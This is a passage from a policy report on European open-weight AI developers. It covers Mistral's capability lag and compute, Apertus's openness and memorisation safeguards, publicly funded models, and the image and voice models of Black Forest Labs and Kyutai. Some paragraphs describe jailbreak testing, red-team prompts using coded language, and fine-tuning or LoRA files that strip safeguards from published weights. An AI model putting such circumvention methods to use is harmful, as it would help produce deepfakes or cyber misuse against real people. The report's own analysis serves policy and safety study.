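| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11 months |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3–4 months |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |
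| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 months |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 154–157 (estimate) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025, or GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 8–11 months |

The figure for Large 2 is the least reliable of those with a measured score, because the frontier had barely moved for a year and GPT-4, by then 16 months old, scored only 1.3 points lower. Overall, Mistral still fell steadily further behind from mid-2024 and then recovered part of the distance with Large 4.

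Epoch's data end before Large 4's release, so its ECI score has to be estimated from models with similar results on the old Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one point ahead of the Large 4 preview on that index, and its predecessor from July has an ECI score of 154.4. The model that Downing found ahead was presumably Kimi K3, Moonshot's best open-weight model at the time, which has an ECI score of 157.3. Large 4 should therefore score between about 154 and 157, the range shown in the last row of the table.

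Two cross-checks give similar estimates of Large 4's lag. If the frontier kept rising at its usual 14 points a year after June, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5, it stood near 168 by the end of October. Large 4 was then 11 to 14 points behind, or 9 to 12 months. The second check uses the new Artificial Analysis index, on which Medium 3.5 has 5 points, Large 4 has 26 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 58. Large 4 is therefore about 40 percent of the way from Medium 3.5 to Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 was near the frontier, the same proportion on Epoch's scale would put Large 4 at about 153, a score that Gemini 3 Pro reached in November 2025, 11 months earlier.

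Ten months is a fair central estimate of the gap. Epoch's scores are uncertain by two or three points, or about two months of progress, and the borrowed score adds more doubt, so anything from six to fourteen months is possible. The true figure is more likely to be above ten than below. Epoch warns that open-weight developers seem to optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. By the same method, Kimi K3 was four or five months behind the frontier in July, and Large 4 had probably not matched it by the end of October. That puts Mistral at least three months behind Moonshot.

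These are averages over many skills. If Large 4 is nearly level with the Chinese models in cybersecurity, its lag there may be closer to the four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for the leading open-weight models. A release limit would most likely apply to dangerous skills like this one, so the general lag could overstate how far European developers are from such a limit.

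### Safety testing before release

When Mistral opened the preview, it announced that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would try to misuse the model in realistic settings until the weights came out. These testers received a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because testing only the protected version would underestimate what outsiders could do with a published copy.

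But in the same announcement, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month, before the testers had finished. It may have been ready to postpone if they had found something alarming, but a public deadline makes that harder. In August, Z.ai had similarly held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). No rule required either company to wait.

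Mistral published a refusal rate with the weights. On the cyber-related prompts in three public tests of harmful requests, the released version refused 96.6 percent on average, compared with 95 percent for the preview, 94 for Kimi K3, 87 for GLM-5.3 and 51 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mistral measured these rates itself and calls its result the highest among open models. The rate helps predict how the model responds when an ordinary user asks for something malicious. But about one request in thirty still gets through, and an attacker running a private copy can rephrase a request as often as necessary.

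More seriously, the figure does not cover fine-tuning, as Maier observes. Fine-tuning is the obvious way to turn the public version into something like the one Mistral reserved for vetted partners. Maier also reports that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in the traffic on its own servers and was adjusting its safeguards in response. Those adjustments do not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

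### Compute and chips

There appears to be no official figure for Large 4's training compute, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, for about two months according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and two months have about 5.2 million seconds. At full speed, the cluster could therefore have done

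3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Real training runs commonly achieve 30 to 40 percent of full speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, the total would be 1.5 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As a check, the rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 49 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 34 trillion tokens. Reaching 2 × 10²⁵ would take 68 trillion, which is a lot of text. If Mistral used less text, or if the two months included long interruptions, the total could be below 10²⁵. It is probably somewhat above that figure, which is the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

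The model's training compute is far below 10²⁶, however. At 40 percent of full speed, the same cluster would need about ten months to reach that level. Mistral would more likely get there with the larger cluster it is building. heise's *Mistral AI* reports that the company is borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris. Its current training cluster, also in France, draws about 10 megawatts, which Stock described to Nolan as "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Using so little compute makes the model's results more impressive, but it also shows that a developer can come within a year of the frontier with a model that a ceiling on compute alone would miss.

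Mistral advertises Large 4 as a sovereign model and promises a European service that it runs itself, independently of other digital providers and under European law. But its models are still trained on American chips. Mistral says it used 3,000 of Nvidia's H200s to train Large 3 and the newer Grace Blackwells to train Large 4. The US government cannot withdraw weights that Mistral has published, but it could make the next model much harder to train by restricting chip sales.

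### Owners

Mistral's largest shareholder after its 2025 funding round was ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. ASML announced in September 2025 that it had invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11 percent. Nvidia and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also took part in the round. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with Samsung among the investors, 蕃新聞 reports. Unless ASML bought more shares then, its stake would have shrunk to about 9.5 percent. ASML, whose sales to China are a central target of American export controls, would still hold a substantial stake in Europe's leading open-weight developer.

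## What do Apertus and other publicly funded models offer?

Europe's publicly funded models offer broad coverage of European languages, careful handling of training data and, in the best cases, full documentation. They are much less capable than Mistral's models. The largest, Switzerland's Apertus, probably used less than half the training compute of Mistral's Large 4 and under 2 percent of what a frontier model used in 2025. A release limit set near the frontier would not affect Apertus. It could affect later public models trained at the AI gigafactories the EU is planning, since one gigafactory could repeat Apertus's training in about a day.

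### Building Apertus

Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They published it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Both are dense models, unlike Mistral's Large 4.

The team trained both sizes of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, according to the technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). About 40 percent of the text is in languages other than English. The team roughly kept the proportions it found on the web, so most of the languages contribute very little text, and a language's presence in the data doesn't mean the model works well in it.

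The team estimates that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is close to the rule-of-thumb estimate of 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²⁴. The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, the centre's supercomputer, and took about 6 million chip-hours. The chips averaged about 31 percent of their full speed, which is ordinary for a run of this size.

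The Swiss team built Apertus partly with foreign technology. It adapted the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, from one of Mistral's. It also wrote a charter of eleven articles on how the model should behave, and used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score answers against the charter. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, agreement with the articles averaged 97 percent among those who took a side, though few people would object to some of the articles, such as "Preventing Harm".

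### Opt-outs and memorised text

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a text file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when crawling. But the web archives used to train most language models go back more than ten years, to a time when hardly any owners had thought about AI.

The Apertus team therefore applied website owners' wishes as of January 2025 to the whole archive. It selected the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that contributed the most text, and downloaded their current robots.txt files. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked content from all the data for 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages.

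The method has gaps. The team treated a site without a robots.txt file as consenting, and it did not check sites outside the two lists. A newspaper can use robots.txt to withdraw its own pages, but not copies of its articles on other sites.

Objections that arrive after release are harder to honour. On the download page *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promises to answer deletion requests by updating its filters and publishing new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to download the new version every six months but doesn't require them to. Users must now leave an email address and accept a usage policy before downloading, so the team can notify them, but the Apache licence still lets them pass the files on to anyone.

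The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. Training normally penalises a model for every token it predicts badly, so the model may learn a passage by heart if it sees it often enough. Apertus uses a variant called the goldfish loss, which ignores some of the tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that are not ignored. About 2 percent of tokens are ignored. A fixed function of the 50 preceding tokens determines which ones, so a passage has the same gaps every time it appears and the model never learns what belongs there. If the model guessed each of the roughly ten gaps in a 500-token passage correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰).

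To test this, the researchers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the model the start of a passage and measured how much of its continuation matched the original. The overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, no higher than for passages the model had never seen, even when a passage had appeared 128 times.

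The protection failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, with an overlap of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. Many copies of these works are on the web, with slightly different spacing or line breaks. Changing a single token moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what falls in the gaps of another. The protection is therefore weakest for the texts that people copy most, and some of those, such as song lyrics, are still under copyright.

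### What "fully open" lets an outsider check

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes full openness as covering weights, data, code, recipes and values. The OSAI Index, which compares AI models' openness component by component, lists Apertus as having both open data and open weights.

Outsiders can study how Apertus was trained, whereas with a model that is only open-weight they can examine the finished model but have to guess how it was made. Anyone can search Apertus's training data for a particular website, rerun the opt-out filter, or look for test questions that leaked into the data and inflated a score. The team also published copies of the model from different points in training, so researchers can trace when it developed a skill or a bias. They can also repeat the memorisation test, because the planted passages are public.

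This openness would also make a limit on training compute easier to enforce. Apertus's data, training logs and intermediate copies of the model are public, so the team would find it very hard to misreport the number of training tokens without being caught.

Few outsiders will repeat the whole training, because six million chip-hours at, say, $2 an hour would cost $12 million. In practice, people check parts of the work. Openness also doesn't remove a model's faults. Ibrahim (2025) reported for the public broadcaster Swissinfo, in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, that Apertus reproduces the biases of large commercial systems.

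### Test results

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first Apertus against other models, including several that European governments had paid for. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. Salamandra is Spanish, Teuken is German and Minerva is Italian. EuroLLM comes from an EU-funded consortium. OLMo 2 is a fully open American model, and the last two rows are open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba.

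| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | 65.3 | 38.0 | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Salamandra 7B | 52.4 | 5.2 | 42.1 | 59.6 |
| Teuken 7B | 49.0 | 11.4 | 39.7 | 53.0 |
| Minerva 7B | 30.7 | 3.5 | 25.6 | 37.4 |
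| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Apertus is the strongest of the European models here except in mathematics, where EuroLLM beats it with a third of the parameters. Apertus also beats OLMo 2 on the two regional tests. But Llama is well ahead in every column, even on questions about Switzerland.

Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters as Apertus 70B and was trained on about the same number of tokens, so a shortage of compute can't explain why Apertus scores lower. Part of the difference comes from later training. Most of the competitors had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves mathematics and coding, and the first Apertus had not. But Apertus 70B was behind even before this stage, scoring 65 on MMLU against 76 for Llama 3.1 70B. The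 choice of data presumably matters, since Meta did not limit itself to openly available text. The Swiss researchers also suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, too low for the larger model. They had no time to try other values at full scale. The 70B model scored only about four points higher than the 8B one, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters.

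Apertus does better in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. When translating from the standard written form of Romansh into German, Apertus 70B scored 44.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 35.6 for Llama. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article in the Swiss trade magazine persoenlich.com, reports that translation into Romansh has since improved markedly. The language's umbrella organisation, also called Lia Rumantscha, credits its own translation system with part of the gain.

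The Apertus team made the unusual decision not to try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Because anyone can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open-weight model, the team left that protection to whoever deploys it. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, Apertus 70B produced harmful answers 32 percent of the time and the EuroLLM preview 8 percent. The team also tested Apertus manually, including with questions about chemical and biological weapons, and found nothing it thought should delay the release. That is believable for a model this weak, but leaving jailbreak resistance to deployers would be much riskier with a model near the frontier.

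### Apertus 1.5 and the argument over its usefulness

The Apertus team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It further trained the existing 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens and the existing 8B model on another 4 trillion. This brings the 70B model's total training compute to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three quarters of the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

The new version can read images and listen to speech, but it answers only in text. A separate program converts each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes, which the model processes like words in a new language. Xu and colleagues report that an optional thinking mode raises the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. They also find that the 8B model leads fully open models of its class in general knowledge and in following instructions, while specialised models remain better at perceiving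 images and transcribing English. But the download page says the model can't use tools such as web search while it is thinking, which is a serious handicap for the long, independent tasks that frontier models now perform.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that some users called Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its launch. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. The gap looks longer on the MMLU benchmark alone. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, scored about 70 percent, and Apertus matched it almost three years later, though the test conditions differed.

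The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool that answers citizens' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models in the quality Liip cares about most, faithfulness, which is how far the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not yet used Apertus for a client.

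Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the release announcement from CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Oleg Lavrovsky, who looks after the project's user community, describes it as a foundation for others to adapt. He told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. Apertus has passed four million downloads on Hugging Face in a year, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets about three million a month.

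Some of those uses fit the builders' aims well. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. According to *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo in September, which gives the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use.

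Ticino could have kept its documents private by running any open-weight model on its own computers, including the stronger Llama. But Llama can't provide a record of its training data. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it needed to know exactly what the model had been trained on. Its representative, Leslie Teo, says this openness reduces performance because a fully open developer has to leave some data out. The builders' answer is therefore convincing for research and for organisations with strict legal requirements. For most other users, a better model with undocumented training data is probably more practical.

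### EU-funded and national models

Most of the other public projects are smaller. The table below uses the rule of thumb to estimate compute for every model except Apertus.

| Model | Main public funder | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | Version 1.5 published in July 2026, version 2.0 planned for 2027 |
| ALIA-40B | Spain | 40 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ | Weights published in 2025 |
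| EuroLLM-22B | EU | 22 billion | 5 × 10²³ | Preview in 2025, then a final version |
| TildeOpen | EU | 30 billion | 4 × 10²³ | Weights published in September 2025 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 7 billion | 3 × 10²³ | First published in 2024, updated in 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU | several sizes | – | Small test models in 2025, project runs until early 2028 |
| GPT-NL | Netherlands | – | – | Training began in 2025 |

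EuroLLM covers all 24 official EU languages. TildeOpen, from the Latvian language technology company Tilde, focuses on smaller languages of northern and eastern Europe. Most tokenizers split Latvian or Estonian words into more pieces than English ones, which makes a model slower and more expensive to use in those languages. Tilde designed its own tokenizer to even out the number of pieces across languages.

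OpenEuroLLM is the most ambitious of the EU projects. About twenty universities, companies and computing centres are working on a family of fully open models for European languages, with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. Mistral raised about eighty times the project's total budget in one funding round in September 2026.

The Dutch project GPT-NL has gone furthest on copyright. Its builders train only on material they have the right to use, including the archives of Dutch news publishers. They plan to charge professional users and share the income with the rights holders. GPT-NL therefore doesn't fit neatly among open models, because free copies would undercut the licence fees.

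Polish researchers took a cheaper approach for some models in the PLLuM family, training Llama and Mistral models further on Polish text. These models keep much of the originals' ability, but the researchers cannot document the data used to train the originals.

### Public computing

The EU-funded projects depend on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. Its machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany. Researchers and companies apply for time on them, and reviewers choose among the applications. Tilde won 2 million chip-hours on LUMI in an EU competition, about a third of what Apertus used on Alps, a Swiss machine outside this scheme.

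These computers are large, but they serve every branch of science. JUPITER has about 24,000 chips of the same type as those in Alps. If all of them were used to train one model, at the speed per chip that the Apertus team achieved, training would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months, compared with more than eleven on Alps. No public body is likely to reserve a national supercomputer for a single model for that long. The Apertus project already takes a large share of Switzerland's public computing, and Lavrovsky concedes that people dispute the allocation.

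Companies at the frontier don't share their machines in this way. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is about 65 times the total for Apertus 1.5, and frontier models have advanced since then.

The gigafactories are the EU's attempt to catch up. They are very large data centres for AI, which public and private investors would pay for together. The European Commission first proposed up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. As of November 2026, the plan was for seven, with about €30 billion of investment expected. Suppose that one site had 100,000 chips like those on which Mistral trained Large 4, working at 35 percent of full speed. In a day it could do

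100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is as much as Apertus 70B has needed so far. It would pass 10²⁶ in about two weeks. In reality many customers would share the site, and the Apertus results show that compute alone doesn't produce a strong model. Still, European developers would no longer lack the hardware to train a model that a US–China ceiling might cover.

Governments would also have more say over such a model than over one that a company trained in its own data centre. A government that pays for a computer can set conditions for its use, so it could probably write a release limit into the terms of access without passing a new AI law. At present, though, public funders tend to ask for the models they pay for to be open.

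## Who else in Europe releases open models?

Apart from Mistral, Europe's private and non-profit developers mostly publish small or specialised models. The two most prominent are Black Forest Labs, a German company whose FLUX models make images, and Kyutai, a French non-profit laboratory whose Moshi model holds spoken conversations. A release limit based on training compute or hacking ability would exclude nearly all of these developers from its scope. Their models can still do harm, mainly through sexual deepfakes and cloned voices, and can run on a home computer.

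### Black Forest Labs

Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024. Its founders had helped develop Stable Diffusion, the image generator popularised by London-based Stability AI. The company has about 100 staff in Freiburg, Germany, and San Francisco, and has raised more than $450 million, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Two thirds of that came from one round in December 2025, which valued the company at $3.25 billion. American investors led that round and the first, and the licence for one of its early models names a US corporation, Black Forest Labs, Inc., as the licensor. The US government may therefore have more direct influence over Black Forest Labs than over Mistral.

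The first FLUX models were diffusion transformers that the company trained by a method called flow matching, as *Out of the Black Forest* explains. A separate network first compresses each training image into a small grid of numbers, x. The training program then mixes x with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

The model receives the mixture, the value of t and a description of the image, and must predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, guided by the user's description. The compression network then expands the result into pixels. The standard version of the newest open model takes 50 of these steps. A "distilled" version, trained to imitate it in larger steps, takes 16.

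The company publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others, which heise's *FLUX.2* calls an "open core" approach:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | August 2024 | 12 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.1 dev | August 2024 | 12 billion | Open weights, non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32 billion | Open weights, non-commercial licence |
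| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | Open weights, non-commercial licence |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | Open weights, FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | – | Company's servers, or weights under a commercial agreement |

None of these is fully open. For example, the European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 dev (*FLUX* entry).

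Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein ranked first among open-weight models in the company's own tests of making and editing images. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that the model scored 91 Elo points more than FLUX.2 klein 9B at making images from text, which means people should prefer its picture about 63 percent of the time. The test included only two closed models, one of them the company's own, so it doesn't show how far Klein is from the best.

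The larger FLUX 3 models are probably near the frontier of their field. FLUX 3 learns from images, video and audio together, on the theory that sounds have to match impacts and movements have to match an object's weight. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), people in early comparisons preferred FLUX 3's videos to those of xAI's Grok Imagine up to 69 percent of the time, but to those of Google's Gemini Omni Flash only 52 percent of the time. The company's latest image model ranks above Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in outside ratings, according to its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). Like Mistral, Black Forest Labs releases what suits its business, and the public can't download the weights of that image model.

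### Kyutai and Moshi

Three billionaires founded Kyutai in Paris in November 2023: Xavier Niel, who owns the telecoms group Iliad, Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping company CMA CGM, and Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google. *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* (Paquette, 2026) reports that they promised €300 million by 2027. Co-founder Alexandre Défossez said in *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (Journal du Net, 2026) that the laboratory started with six people and had only 22 in June 2026. In September it set up a commercial arm, Kyutai Transfer, to sell its technology to companies.

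Kyutai is best known for Moshi, a "full-duplex" speech model, meaning it can listen and talk at the same time. Voice assistants used to pass each request through a chain of programs. One detected when the user stopped speaking, another transcribed the words, a language model wrote a reply, and the last read it aloud. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) object in *Moshi* that this takes several seconds, discards tone of voice and assumes that people take turns. In real conversations, two people speak at once 10 to 20 percent of the time.

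Moshi works directly with sound. A component called Mimi splits the audio into 80-millisecond frames (12.5 per second) and turns each frame into eight tokens. The first token mostly records what the speaker is saying, and the other seven record how it sounds. Each token has one of 2,048 possible values, which takes 11 bits, so speech needs only 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second. Mimi can also turn the tokens back into sound.

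Moshi keeps two of these streams, one for the user's audio and one for its own. In every frame it receives eight tokens from the microphone and produces eight of its own, even if they encode silence, so it never needs to detect whose turn it is. If the user interrupts, the interruption appears in the user's stream and Moshi can react in the next frame.

Producing all these tokens with one large model would be too slow, so Moshi uses two networks. The larger one, which Kyutai built from its own 7-billion-parameter language model, Helium, runs once per frame and summarises the conversation so far. A much smaller one then produces the frame's tokens one by one. It predicts a piece of the text Moshi is about to say before it predicts the sound. Kyutai calls this the "Inner Monologue". It lets the model draw on what Helium learned from text, and the team found that it greatly improved the quality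 of Moshi's speech.

Moshi's theoretical delay is 160 milliseconds, or two frames of 80 milliseconds each. It has to wait for one full frame, and it produces the finer details of its voice one frame after the content. In practice the delay is about 200 milliseconds on a single mid-range Nvidia chip, compared with the average of about 230 that people take to answer each other.

Moshi is fast but not very clever. Kyutai admits in its slides, *Moshi*, that the model sometimes replies too quickly, stays silent or misses the point. Almost two years after the first demonstration, Défossez still called it a research prototype because it couldn't reason at length or use tools.

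Moshi has been influential because others have built on it. Its weights have a CC BY 4.0 licence (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025), so anyone may use them if they credit Kyutai. Nvidia based PersonaPlex on Moshi, and Défossez says that speech models from Alibaba and Mistral also reuse Kyutai's work. *MultiTalk* (2026) trained the public weights further on 54,400 hours of English and Chinese dialogue to create a bilingual version that can follow a group conversation. Kyutai has not published the recordings it trained Moshi on, so Moshi is open-weight rather than fully open, although Défossez describes Kyutai as entirely open.

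Kyutai has expanded into new areas in 2026. In January it released Pocket TTS, a small model that reads text aloud, and in February it released Hibiki-Zero, which translates speech as the speaker talks. MoshiRAG, released in April, lets Moshi send hard questions to a text model while it keeps talking. MIRA, released in July, is a "world model" that generates a playable version of the video game Rocket League. Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen also founded KE:SAI, a laboratory for robotics and other physical AI.

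### Smaller developers

Several other companies have made notable open releases since 2025. None of the releases listed here is a large general model that its developer trained from scratch:

| Developer | Base | Recent open release | Purpose | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | New York and Paris | SmolLM3 (2025) | General text, fully open | 3 billion |
| Stability AI | London | Stable Audio Open Small (2025) | Short sounds and music | 341 million |
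| LightOn | Paris | LightOnOCR-2 (2026) | Reading scanned documents | 1 billion |
| Pleias | Paris | Baguettotron (2025) | Text, trained on synthetic data | 321 million |
| Aleph Alpha | Heidelberg | TFree-HAT (2025) | Text without a conventional tokenizer | 7 billion |
| Multiverse Computing | San Sebastián | HyperNova 60B (2026) | Compressed version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 60 billion |
| Prior Labs | Freiburg | TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | Predicting missing values in tables | under 100 million |

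New European developers of open models keep appearing. Roux (2026) reports in *Olala mini, le LLM d'OVH qui tourne sur un GPU* that the French cloud company OVH has a language model, Olala mini, that runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. *Gradium publie en open source Phonon, un modèle de synthèse vocale* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that Gradium, a company that came out of Kyutai, published speech models in October with as few as 31 million parameters.

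Successful European developers often end up with foreign or larger owners. Aleph Alpha was once Germany's main hope for a large language model, but it turned to software for companies and government agencies in 2024. In April 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere announced that it would acquire Aleph Alpha. A month later, SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced that it would buy Prior Labs. Hugging Face was started by French founders but has its headquarters in New York. A European government that wanted to influence what these companies publish would sometimes have to persuade a parent company on another continent.

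### Why a general limit would miss them

Moshi shows how far these models are from the thresholds under discussion. Helium has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2.1 × 10¹² ≈ 9 × 10²² FLOP.

The later training on audio probably used less compute than that, so the total is below 2 × 10²³, less than a five-hundredth of a hypothetical 10²⁶ ceiling. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, used about the same amount. Black Forest Labs has not published the training compute for FLUX, which could be considerably higher.

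A limit based on tests of dangerous capabilities would not cover most of the models in the table either, because an image generator can't find a flaw in a bank's software and a model that reads invoices can't help design a pathogen. HyperNova is the most capable general model listed, but withholding it would achieve little because it is a smaller version of a model OpenAI had already published.

A limit could cover specialised models only if its drafters wrote separate tests for them. Such tests would make sense for some fields, such as protein design, but the European developers described here don't work in those fields.

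### Deepfakes and cloned voices

When image and voice models cause harm, the victims are usually individuals, and the person misusing the model needs little money or skill. One compressed version of FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on a gaming computer with 8 GB of graphics memory and generates an image in under nine seconds on a mid-range card. Anyone who wants to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude can do so in private unless the model's safeguards prevent it.

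Black Forest Labs has tried harder than most developers to stop its models from producing sexual images of real people and of children. Its paper *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the safeguards on FLUX.2. The company removed pornography from the training data and used tools from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, to remove known images of child abuse. It then fine-tuned the models to suppress sexual images of real people and of children. It also supplies filters that check requests and pictures, and its licences for the most capable open models require users to run these filters.

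Before Black Forest Labs released the FLUX.2 models, an outside firm called Cinder tested them with nearly 4,000 prompts. In some, Cinder asked for illegal images outright. In others, it used coded language or tried to assemble an illegal image from innocent parts. The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the extra fine-tuning had removed 77 to 98 percent of the failures found in earlier versions. Black Forest Labs paid for the tests, but they are better evidence than most open-weight developers offer.

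The tests did not cover fine-tuning, as the company acknowledges. The usual way to fine-tune an image model is with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes the model's behaviour. It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 17 million numbers, but B and A together may need only 131,000, under 1 percent as many. A hobbyist can train such a file at home and share it online. Most LoRAs are harmless and teach a model a drawing style or a product's appearance, which is why Black Forest Labs supported them in FLUX 3 Image Klein from launch. The same method can also teach a model what the company removed. The company expects its safeguards to make this harder, which is plausible, but it has not measured how much harder.

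The filters are also optional for some models. FLUX.2 klein 4B comes under Apache 2.0, which doesn't oblige anyone to use one.

Open voice models are being released with fewer restrictions. When Kyutai released a speech model with 1.6 billion parameters in July 2025, it withheld the component that copies a voice from a recording and offered a set of approved voices instead. Pocket TTS, released six months later, can clone a voice from any audio sample on the user's own machine, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. The model has only 100 million parameters and doesn't need a graphics card. Voice cloning helps people who are losing their voice to illness, and Kyutai has a project for them. It would also help a fraudster impersonate someone's grandson on the phone. Other open models could already clone voices, so Kyutai probably added convenience more than a new danger.

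### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Pressure for a ban grew at the start of the year, after people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok had used FLUX in 2024 but had long since switched to xAI's own closed image model, so open weights are not the only source of the problem.

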